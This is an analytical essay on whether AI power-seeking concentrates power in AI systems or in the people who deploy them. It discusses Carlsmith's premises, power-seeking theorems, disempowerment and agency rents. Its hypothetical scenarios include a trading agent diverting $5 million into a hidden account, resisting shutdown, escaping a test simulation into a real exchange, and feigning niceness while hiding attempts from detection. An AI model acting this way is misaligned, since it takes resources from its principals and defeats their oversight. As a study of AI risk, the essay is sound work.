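# Does AI power-seeking concentrate power in AI systems or in the people who deploy them?

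## The question and the meaning of power

AI power-seeking is an AI system's pursuit of money, computing capacity, access or influence because these help with almost any goal. Writers on AI risk have mostly worried that a system with goals its makers never intended might gather so much power that people could no longer stop it. Newer work describes a danger in which the systems stay obedient and the people who run them end up with too much power. Writers in both groups expect that AI systems may become better than people at acquiring power. A system can acquire power without keeping any of it, and the two groups differ over who would keep what the systems acquire.

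### The trading account

Suppose a company puts $1 million into an account and gives control of it to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions by itself instead of only answering questions. The company tells the agent to make money, and after a while the account holds $100 million. Who has become more powerful, the company or the agent?

Most people would say the company holds the power, and in the simple version of the story they are right, because the agent handled the money much as a fund manager handles a client's savings. Small changes to the story make that answer doubtful. It depends on three tests that separate holding power from handling it for someone else: who chooses the goals, who can revoke the mandate without suffering too much harm, and who can spend the proceeds on something new.

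In the plain version, the company passes all three tests. It chose profit as the aim and can choose another at any time. It can cut off the agent's access and lose only the future earnings. It can take the money out and buy a factory or pay for a political campaign, while the agent can only place more trades.

Now suppose the $100 million sits in thousands of interlocking positions that only the agent knows how to unwind. If stopping the agent would cost $2 million, the company is still in charge. But if stopping it would cost $95 million, and the company has borrowed against the account, management will probably never use its formal right to do so. The company has then lost the practical ability to change its mind, even if the agent is following its instruction exactly. No sharp line separates bearable costs from unbearable ones, and a loss that would ruin a family firm might barely affect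 a large bank.

The spending test matters most when the agent starts to keep resources for itself. Suppose it moves $5 million of the company's $100 million into an account the company doesn't know about, then rents computing capacity for its own purposes. The agent now holds that money, because it decides how to use it and the company can't find it to take it back. Wide discretion alone does not have this effect. An agent that chooses freely among ten thousand possible trades still has no wealth of its own if every trade is for the company's profit.

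Different parties can also pass different tests of power. The company may set the aim, while the developer that supplies the AI model can shut off access and a lender has first claim on the profits. They then share power, and a dispute among them would show how much each has.

### What counts as power, and who acts for whom

In this report, power means resources and abilities, such as money, computing capacity, access, authority and armed force, that help an agent pursue many different goals. The definition follows *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets out the case for fearing misaligned AI premise by premise. Carlsmith also suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, since more options make it more likely that at least one is good.

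On this definition, the $100 million is power whoever holds it. Other definitions make power depend on who holds it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. An agent with no preferences beyond its instructions could run the account for years and have no power of its own in their sense, although it would have access to a great deal of power in Carlsmith's. The sentence "AI systems will acquire power" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other. Carlsmith's definition is better for tracking how much power accumulates, but it must be combined with the three tests to determine whose power it is.

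Weber's mention of resistance raises the question of whether one party's gain in power is another's loss. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) separates power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. Power-to can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Illegitimate power over someone, by contrast, always disempowers that person. Carlsmith's definition concerns power-to, so a gain in power by AI systems doesn't by itself imply that people lose any. Profits from outguessing other traders come largely at those traders' expense, whereas profits from a new mining technique might leave more metal for everybody. *Extreme power concentration*, a research map on the forum LessWrong, treats military,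 political and ideological power as closer to zero-sum than economic power, and in those areas a gain in one actor's capacity usually does leave someone else with less.

A principal is a person or organisation for whom an AI system acts. A deployer is the person, company or state that puts the system to work. The deployer is normally a principal, but a system can have several. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. If the trading company rents its agent from such a developer, both have some claim on the agent's obedience, and the revocation test may favour the developer.

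In this report, an AI actor is an AI system, or a group of them, that its principals cannot readily overrule and that directs power towards ends no human principal set. The agent with the hidden $5 million is a small one. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, uses "AI actors" differently, to mean the people and organisations that deploy or operate AI.

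Power-seeking means choosing actions because they increase the chooser's power, whether or not anyone authorised them. An agent is seeking power if it rents more computing capacity because that would help with whatever comes next, even if the company approves. Carlsmith's worry is narrower, covering only active efforts to gain or keep power that the designers did not intend and that arise from problems with the system's objectives. He compares this to an employee stealing from the company, as opposed to giving a bad presentation. By that standard, an agent that misjudges a share price and loses the million has failed but is not misaligned, because it was still trying to make money for the company.

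Carlsmith admits that the word "intended" is imprecise. For example, a company might deploy an agent even though it thinks the agent will probably seize power in ways the company does not want. He counts such cases as unintended, but concedes that this choice is not especially principled.

An operator-aligned system does what its principal intends, whatever the effect on everyone else. The LessWrong map assumes that developers have more or less solved the problem of building such systems, which its author calls "a tall ask", and argues that the danger of concentrated power remains. An operator-aligned trading agent would give all $100 million to the company, even if the company wanted to use the money to corrupt a legislature.

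### Concentration, shift and disempowerment

*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts world output at $110 trillion a year, so one account of $100 million is about a millionth of it. The profile notes that no company now earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6%, and even that overstates its share, since much of a retailer's revenue goes straight to its suppliers. Power today is very unequal but still has many holders. The outcomes that worry people would need many such agents working well beyond the stock market, and there are several kinds of outcome that are easy to confuse.

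Power concentration means that most power ends up with a small number of actors, human or AI. Suppose the company's agents outearn everyone else's, year after year, until its five owners can buy any rival and finance any government. Power has then concentrated entirely in human hands. There is no settled view of how small the number of actors must be. Rose Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile*, a companion post to her 80,000 Hours profile, reports that some people worry mainly about one person or a handful in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power.

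A power shift means that power passes from humans to AI systems but may stay spread over many of them. For example, a million agents with different aims could each run an account, with no former principal able to stop its agent. No agent would dominate the others, and an economist measuring concentration might find nothing alarming, even though people would have lost most of their power.

Human disempowerment means that people become less able to run their own lives or to influence where society goes. It can happen without power becoming concentrated or shifting to AI actors. Before distinguishing several forms of disempowerment by AI takeover, Bales mentions a world that AI systems have made so complex that people can no longer understand it well enough to shape it. People could lose influence in this way without anyone taking it from them. Concentrated wealth, in turn, need not disempower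 the majority. Stead and Hobbs build this into their definition of the extreme case of concentration, which has three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people severely, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company could grow enormously rich from AI and meet only the first condition, so long as courts and tax offices could still enforce the law against it.

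It also matters whether "human disempowerment" means that most people lose power or that humanity as a whole does. If five owners of AI systems rule the world, nearly everyone has lost power, but humanity as a whole has not, because humans still make the decisions.

### Hadshar's grid and what it leaves out

In 2025 Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, drew a two-by-two grid of the ways AI could concentrate power. One axis shows whether humans or AI systems end up with the power. The other shows whether some actor consciously seeks the concentration or it emerges from circumstances that nobody planned. The trading agents can illustrate all four cells.

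| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
| Some actor seeks it | The chief executive orders agents that secretly obey only him, and uses them to take over rivals and then ministries | Agents divert money from their accounts, buy computing capacity and resist shutdown |
| It emerges | Firms with slightly better agents keep outearning the rest, until a few owners hold most wealth | Firms hand decision after decision to copies of one agent to keep up, and its leanings come to settle where money goes |

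The vertical axis measures how deliberate the process is, not how fast it happens, as Hadshar's examples show. A cabal of politicians that spends ten years undermining a democracy before seizing power is acting slowly but deliberately. If AI systems become extraordinarily persuasive before anyone has defences, and competitors fail to agree not to use them, the damage might take a few months without anyone having planned it.

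She treats both axes as spectra and sees little value in enforcing strict boundaries along them. She thinks most scenarios will combine human and AI power and be partly planned and partly accidental. She also sees no obvious reason to prefer one end of either axis. In her view, rule by a few humans is not clearly better than rule by AI systems, and she would like those who think it is to argue for it. The 80,000 Hours profile takes the same position in a note, but covers only human concentration because some of the dynamics are specific to human actors.

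The profile's fictional company, Apex AI, shows how human power can gradually become AI power. Apex supplies the AI advisers and security systems for a government council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035 its systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see, so that every major decision suits the executives of Apex and its partner. This is still a case of human power, because the executives choose the ends. But suppose they too learn about the world only through those systems, and approve whatever the systems recommend. They could still issue orders, but it is much less clear whether they would ever have grounds to depart from the recommendations, and the ends test no longer gives a clear answer.

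The two columns are still worth keeping apart because the same evidence can affect the two threats differently. The LessWrong map quotes Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups, as saying that in both threats humanity builds superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In an AI takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable therefore supports both fears. Evidence that they are becoming more obedient weakens the fear of a takeover but strengthens the fear of a coup, because an obedient AI is a better tool for a would-be dictator. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests that doubts about alignment could deter power-seekers, who would have to worry that the AI might turn on them.

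Hadshar finds her own grid too coarse. She points out that a takeover by misaligned AI, or a gradual loss of human influence, could spread power over many systems instead of concentrating it. She offers no firm view on which outcome is more likely.

The grid sorts only cases in which power concentrates, so it leaves out two more outcomes. In one, power stays widely spread among people. The 80,000 Hours profile lists several ways this could happen: AI may turn out less capable than its developers hope, automated AI research may fail to give any developer a lasting lead, competition may keep good models within ordinary customers' reach, or voters and regulators may redistribute the gains. In the trading case, rivals with equally good agents would compete away much of the $99 million profit. Shared ownership can also spread power. If the account belongs to a pension fund with 200,000 members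 who elect its trustees, the $100 million comes to $500 each, and no member can do much with that alone.

The other missing outcome is power held by institutions that nobody controls. This differs from the grid's emergent row, which covers how power became concentrated but still has someone holding it at the end. Suppose the company's agent trades with the agents of its lenders and suppliers under contracts that penalise any interruption, and a standing rule reinvests all the profits. The managers cannot afford the penalties for stopping it. The agent has no aims beyond its instructions, so it is not an AI actor. The owners are rich on paper but cannot withdraw the money. Nobody passes the three tests, even though the account keeps growing.

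Carlsmith's scheme is hard to apply to such a case. He counts corporations and nations as "human" agents, though not necessarily innocuous ones. He distinguishes them from AI because human abilities limit them and human values guide them. That is reasonable for a company with employees, but it becomes harder to apply as AI agents replace the staff. Carlsmith himself says that a fully non-human corporation would lack those constraints.

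## The argument from seeking power to holding it

The usual argument that AI systems will end up with power begins with the goals of a capable agent and ends with people no longer in control. In the trading example, it is an argument that the hidden $5 million would be only the start. Spelled out, it has seven steps:

1. AI systems become able to gain power, because they outdo people at work such as research, strategy and persuasion.
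2. Some of these systems have goals that no principal gave them.
3. Power would help them achieve those goals.
4. They seek power for that reason.
5. They succeed, although people and other AI systems oppose them.
6. They keep what they have gained.
7. Their holdings grow until people no longer control the course of events.

Bales observes that writers on AI takeover have mostly tried to show that AI systems might seize vast power. They have paid much less attention to whether people would lose theirs as a result.

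### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divides his version of the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Part of the argument it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for those plans | Ability to gain power | 65% |
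| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | None directly, but it explains why the systems would exist | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Goals of their own, and the usefulness of power | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | Seeking, with some success | 65% |
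| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Success, retention and displacement | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation | None, since it concerns how bad the outcome is | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for all the premises gives about 5%. Leaving out the last premise, which has no bearing on who holds power, gives 5.4%, and the first four give 13.5%. His figures therefore imply a wide gap between seeking power and holding it. Even if AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage, he thinks it more likely than not that people will not permanently lose control.

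In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The update gives only a new total, so readers can't tell whether he raised his estimate for AI systems seeking power or for their holding it. He also warns against relying on the numbers. His low and high estimates for the premises give results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

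Carlsmith (2025) remains concerned about misalignment. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he describes himself as substantially more worried about it than the median person there. He expects this to affect how much he stresses misalignment relative to other threats, such as AI-powered authoritarianism, which he also cares about.

The trillion-dollar threshold is an awkward measure of power because damage to others isn't necessarily a gain for the AI. Carlsmith compares the sum to the damage from about six Hurricane Katrinas, but a hurricane does damage without gaining power. Suppose the trading agent's secret transfer comes to light, investors panic, and markets lose $1 trillion. The damage meets the threshold, but the agent has $5 million at most, and probably nothing once the bank freezes the account.

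### Why seeking is not enough

The case for lasting success therefore depends almost entirely on the premise to which Carlsmith gives 40%. Wanting power does little to support that premise. Every candidate in an election seeks office, but most lose, and a winner can lose the next election. Carlsmith himself calls the step from seeking power to getting or keeping it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale.

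He finds obstacles on many of the routes by which a misaligned system might gain power. A system that hacks well by today's standards would have to beat the defences of its own time, which people may have strengthened with AI. Extra computing capacity would let it run more copies of itself, but other buyers will want the same chips, and a chip factory costs billions of dollars. Secrecy gets harder as a project grows, because laboratories and factories are difficult to hide. A system could also outperform every individual human and still lose to a large organisation equipped with AI that obeys it. The opposition would be stronger still if people with similar resources can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, which is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

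Several of these obstacles remain after the system has succeeded. It has to keep stolen money hidden and pay for rented computers every month. Similarly, an agent that gets an agency rent, the surplus available because its principal cannot fully observe or replace it, still has to stop the principal from taking that surplus back.

One reply is that a system with good judgement would not try to gain power until it expected to succeed. Carlsmith notes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. An attempt would then be some evidence that the system will succeed. Such a system might behave well long after deployment and act only when, for example, other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the system can wait. An agent whose developer plans to replace it next month may have to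 choose between acting now with a poor chance of success and having no chance later.

Another reply is that no particular system has to win. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's way of breaking down the risk may bias readers towards low estimates. The reviewer would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. This question bears on holding power because such a state would have to withstand every later attempt to seize power as well as the first. If a hundred independent attempts each had a 1% chance of lasting success, the chance that at least one would last would be about 63%.

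Real attempts would not be independent, because people respond to failures. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and he points out that societies have held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. But he also gives reasons why correction might fail. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies they can detect. Cautious companies may lose business to reckless ones. And if capabilities advance very quickly, there may be too little time to learn from one failure before the next. He cites climate change as a case where warnings were not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

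People might also lose only some of their power and be unable to take it back. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that destroying them would mean shutting down the internet. Governments might prefer to confine it to some limited domain and share power with it. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its share, and its continued presence would give it opportunities to do so.

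### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The step from having goals to finding power useful has received the most mathematical attention. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that a tendency to seek power can arise without human instincts. Some researchers dismiss the fear of power-seeking machines as a projection of those instincts.

They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent moving between states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the state it reaches next depends on that action and perhaps on chance. It collects a reward that depends on its state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

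An agent stands at a fork and is rewarded only for the end state it reaches. The left path leads to a single end state, which could be shutdown. The right path leads to a junction with a choice of three end states. Each of the four end states has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest. Since three of the four are on the right, an optimal agent goes right in 75% of cases, even though nothing in the setup penalizes shutdown or rewards having more options.

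The rewards don't have to be random. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states, and the 10 lands on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. Any four different numbers would give the same split. The theorems generalise this symmetry to cases where the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. For any starting rewards, at least as many reshufflings then favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" when they claim that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

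They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, starting from that state, to achieve whatever goal it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V\*(s, γ) is the total reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

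If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. So going right counts as power-seeking on this definition, and it is usually the optimal choice.

No real system is perfectly optimal, so a follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement of optimality. It covers decision-makers that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting. These include any that choose according to expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability.

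Neither result shows that an AI would win a struggle for power. In the fork example, three in four is how often the right path is worth taking, not the agent's chance of getting past someone who wants to stop it. The agent stays in its chosen end state forever only because the model defines an end state that way. A modeler could add guards who sometimes drag the agent back to the left, but would have to decide how strong the guards are, and that is much of what people disagree about in the real case.

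Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible, and they leave it to future work to extend the theory to systems that developers actually train.

### The objections of Thorstad and Gallow

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems give little direct support to the argument that AI power-seeking will lead to catastrophe. That argument requires many agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, which is a stronger claim than that power is useful for many goals or that many agents pursue it. As an example, Thorstad says he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

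His objection to the counting method seems to me the strongest part of the paper.

The theorems count all the ways of assigning rewards, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Thorstad imagines someone who can help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Three of these options are wrong, so most ways of reassigning the moral values among the four options would make helping wrong. Nobody would infer from this that an ordinarily decent person is likely to attack her.

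The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the fork example, shutdown could be split into ten separate states in which the agent only counts sheep. With independent random rewards, the best end state would then lie on the shutdown side ten times in thirteen, although nothing important about shutdown has changed.

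A defender of the theorems could answer that an intelligent agent would see the ten states as similar and value them alike. That is sensible, but then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number. The defender could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but Thorstad replies that developers would then have an easy way to make agents harmless.

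He also doubts that an agent clever enough to defeat humanity would be simple enough for these models to describe, or that it would lack all moral motivation. Turner and Tadepalli's extension partly answers the objection about simplicity, since it covers a wider range of decision-makers. But as Thorstad points out, Turner and Tadepalli conjecture rather than prove that training will give advanced systems internal goals that shift with the reward settings.

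Thorstad reports narrower results from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Assuming little about an agent's designers, Gallow finds that the agent would tend only to preserve its options, preserve its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might not preserve the agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent with some bias towards keeping its options open won't necessarily do everything possible to keep them.

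The best replies give reasons to worry about bad goals, but those reasons are claims about training and motivation that do not follow from the theorems. Carlsmith argues that current training methods select systems for how they behave on some measurable test, without giving developers direct control over what the systems aim at. If so, the developers' good intentions may not be enough. He also does not expect intelligence to bring good motives. A program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned what people mean by "right".

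An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals more directly with taking resources from others. Its agent allocates resources among regions of the universe. If the most it could lose by changing a region is c units of value, it will strip that region whenever doing so lets it gain more than c elsewhere. Thorstad replies that designers could give the region where people live a high weight, and then the agent would want to move resources into it. The model also doesn't show that the agent would succeed in taking resources from people. Its result covers only strategies that return at least the resources they use, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares call "cheap lunches", and taking resources from a population that fights back might use more than it returns.

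Thorstad's criticisms show that a proof about the usefulness of options cannot establish how far a trained system would go to gain power, though they do not show that AI systems won't seek it. Even if he is wrong about what the proof can establish, the theorems do not address whether a system that seeks power would gain it or keep it.

### From AI power to human disempowerment

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power and keep it. Since they can gain power-to without anyone else losing it, he asks what else would have to be true for people to lose out. He distinguishes three things people could lose, and each loss has its own requirements.

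*Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over players, by contrast, is legitimate because they have agreed to it and benefit from it. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This makes sense only if the system is strong enough to control people but not so strong that their work is useless to it and their resistance harmless. Bales calls this range of abilities a "Goldilocks zone". Such a zone may not exist, or AI systems may pass through it quickly.

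The argument also requires force to work better than trade. Countries often get what they want from each other with fewer losses by trading than by fighting, and the same might be true of an AI system. People could retaliate against force with the AI systems they still controlled, and if many systems were competing, people might also find allies among the other systems. Bales accepts that economic influence can itself become a form of domination, but showing that it would takes a further argument.

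*Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can no longer get food or shelter. This is most likely if an AI system has what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales and are never satisfied. In his example of a stock-trading system, a broad goal would be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, and a narrow one would be to advise on a single trade within the next minute. The instruction in the trading account was much closer to the broad goal.

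Even without a Goldilocks zone, a system that wants all the available land and energy could ruin the lives of people who are neither useful nor dangerous to it. Many modest systems might together do the same, even if each used only a little.

*Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Broad goals make this more likely too, since a system with a small task has little reason to control that direction. But it could happen while people live well. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. People would still govern their own affairs but would have no say in most of what happened. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment.

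These losses also differ in how long the AI would need to hold power. Domination ends when the AI loses its power over people. Incapacitation can last longer, since a system that destroyed a country's food supply would cause terrible harm even if engineers shut it down the next day. Disenfranchisement requires either lasting control or damage so severe that people cannot recover their influence. An AI system could therefore take power away from people without keeping much of it.

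Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one accepts the assumptions of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early and prominent writers on AI risk. They assume that AI systems will be far more capable than people, have broad goals, and seek power without limit. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

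### What a short-lived break-in would show

If AI systems tend to seek power, Carlsmith thinks people will probably see and correct the tendency first in comparatively weak systems. He calls such cases "warning shots", and his examples include agents that lie to people, break out of contained environments or get unauthorised access to resources. He would rather these cases came early, while the systems are easier to control and there is still time to learn from them.

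How much would a warning shot reveal about lasting power? Suppose a developer tests the trading agent in a simulated market before renting it out. The agent escapes the simulation and breaks into a real stock exchange's computers to look for clues about how the developer will score the test. A week later, the developer notices and shuts the agent down.

This would be good evidence that an agent can take access nobody gave it and succeed against a real organisation, but much weaker evidence that the agent was seeking lasting power. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little use for the exchange afterwards. In Bales's terms, its goal is narrow, although it pursues that goal by drastic means. The access would become lasting power only if some copy of the agent kept running, with a way back in and a reason to use it.

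Carlsmith finds it plausible that deployed systems will steal money, seize control of infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will still contain and correct those systems.

Each successful shutdown would count against the idea that an agent able to break into a company can already keep power. But an agent that had kept its access undetected would be missing from the record, so a list of short-lived break-ins cannot show that all break-ins are short-lived. Carlsmith expects this problem to get worse, because more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts people would detect. He adds that the period of visible attempts could be very short, since an agent may need similar understanding to see what power is good for and to avoid getting caught. A fall in known incidents could mean that developers had fixed the problem, or that the systems had become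 better at avoiding detection.

Brief access can also have lasting effects. An hour in the trading company's account would be enough time for the agent to move $5 million out of it. If the company then cut off the agent's access, the agent might still have the money. Whether it could keep the money would depend on whether the company or a court could trace it, and on whether anyone would keep selling the agent the computing capacity it needs to run.

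## Whether an AI agent can keep part of what it earns

The trading agent stole its hidden $5 million. An agent can also gain resources by doing its job, if the principal has to pay it more than the work costs, a surplus called an agency rent. A company will try to reverse a theft it discovers, but it has usually agreed to pay a rent and would get worse work if it stopped paying.

### A job with hidden effort

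Suppose a company hires an agent for a job that either succeeds or fails. Careful work costs the agent 4 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Careless work costs it nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. The company sees the result but not the effort, and it cannot pay the agent less than zero.

Paying for failure would only make carelessness more attractive, so the company pays w for success and nothing for failure. A careful agent expects to gain 0.8w − 4 and a careless one expects 0.4w, so care is at least as good for the agent only if w is 10 or more. When w is 10, the careful agent expects to receive 8, bears a cost of 4, and keeps a rent of 4.

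The rent exists because the company cannot tell effort from luck. With 10 on offer, an agent that took no care would still expect 4, so the company has to leave a careful agent at least that much. In general,

rent = c × q / (p − q)

where c is the cost of care, and p and q are the chances of success with care and without it.

Monitoring lowers q, the careless success rate. If the company adds checks that cut it to 0.1, w falls to about 5.71, expected pay to 4.57, and the rent to 0.57. The company saves about 3.43 a job, so it would buy the checks at any price below that. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies this kind of choice for AI agents, with a principal who sees a first signal of the agent's work and can pay to inspect further.

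The company might also decide that careful work costs too much. Suppose success is worth 15 to the company. Careful work then brings in 12 on average, which leaves 4 after pay, while careless work brings in 6 and requires no pay. The company will accept careless work and the agent will get no rent, even though care would have added 6 in value at a cost of 4. The company will pay for care only if success is worth more than 20, so the agent earns rent only on the more valuable jobs.

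The agent's rent in this example depends on the rule against negative pay, which economists call limited liability. If the company could fine the agent, it could pay 6 for success and charge 4 for failure. The gap would still be 10, so the agent would still take care, but its expected pay would be 4 and its rent zero. *Providing Certainty* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that in the standard wage model the principal can cut pay by the same amount for every result without changing what the agent prefers to do. In a different model in the paper, an agent can earn a rent without limited liability.

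An AI system with no money cannot pay a fine, which suggests that limited liability fits it well, though it may have something else to lose. If the agent cares about staying in use, a threat to replace it after a failure works like a fine. The company can then get careful work for less than it would have to pay an agent that was indifferent to shutdown.

The agent's rent also depends on how complex a contract the principal is willing to write. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) works through a case with three levels of effort. The best contract for the principal gives the principal 3.5 and leaves the agent a surplus of 0.5. Such contracts are often hard to understand and sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities, so a principal may prefer to give the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. In this case, a half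 share would get the same effort but leave the principal with 3 and the agent with a surplus of 1.

### What an AI system could receive as pay

AI systems don't normally draw wages. "Pay" in the model can be anything that the agent values and the principal can grant or withhold.

The most obvious thing an agent could keep is spare computing capacity. Suppose the trading company can't tell how much computing each job needs, so it gives its agent $10,000 worth a month. If the agent needs only $8,000 worth, it can use the rest for its own purposes. The agent could also keep access, such as a permanent login to a lender's systems, because renewing the login for every trade takes too long. The company might also let the agent approve small trades alone, because reviewing them would cost more than the mistakes that review would prevent.

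None of these is a rent if the agent uses it only for the company. Discretion is also hard to save. An agent cannot carry this month's unreviewed decisions over to next year, so it would have to use them to get something that lasts.

If an AI agent is paid in money, the money will probably go to someone else. Dütting and colleagues consider paying a marketing agent according to the profit or audience engagement it produces, whereas providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed. The provider would still receive the payment. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that economists who treat AI agents as money-maximisers are to some extent conflating the agents with their for-profit providers. In the worked example, the rent of 4 might go to the provider's shareholders. The customer would then have lost some money to other humans,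 and the provider would still have to worry about what its agent was keeping from both of them.

Perhaps no rent is necessary. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that most humans dislike work, whereas developers can "ostensibly" design an AI agent's rewards so that it doesn't shirk. Monitoring and enforcement would then be unnecessary. In the formula above, c would be zero, and so would the rent.

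The word "ostensibly" matters because Hadfield and Koh also compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot specify every reward correctly, just as a contract cannot cover every situation, so people cannot be sure what the agent is optimising. Even an agent that does not dislike work may have something else it would rather do with the same computing time, and giving that up would be its cost of care.

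### Christiano, Hanson and the size of rents

In 2019 two writers disagreed over whether rents could lead to disaster. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from one powerful system surprising its makers. He described a slower process in which AI systems gain influence mainly by being useful.

The first part of *What failure looks like* concerns goals that people can measure easily. Machine learning can search through huge numbers of strategies for reducing reported crime, which is not the same as preventing crime. Another example is the difference between wealth on paper and effective control over resources. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but they would fail, and advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

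The second part concerns what Christiano calls influence-seeking patterns. Training tries out many possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that perform well. A system that sought influence would perform well, because that is how it would gain influence. If developers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, an influence-seeking system's best strategy would be to seem nice. Christiano does not know how often such systems would appear. Training changes systems gradually, so it might give a system roughly the right goals before the system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

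Influence-seeking systems could spread through companies, police forces and ministries. Early on, they would provide services that earn money for themselves and their owners. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company, for example, "may just take the money and run". *What failure looks like* places the real danger at the point where society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, these systems might stop cooperating because they now cared more about who would have influence afterwards. Control might also be lost without a visible disaster, for example if military leaders issued an order and nobody carried it out.

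The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this was a story about agents failing their principals, a problem economists have studied at length. He could easily believe that rents grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI doubles what people get done, agents might collect twice the rent and people would still be better off. He read Christiano as predicting that rents and failures would grow so much faster than the activity that people would be worse off than without AI. He knew of no research that supported this.

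Hanson also denied that smarter agents are worse agents. Economic models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting rents are still "limited and modest". He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers, and Hanson suspected it would do better. He placed the burden of argument on those who think AI agents are radically different.

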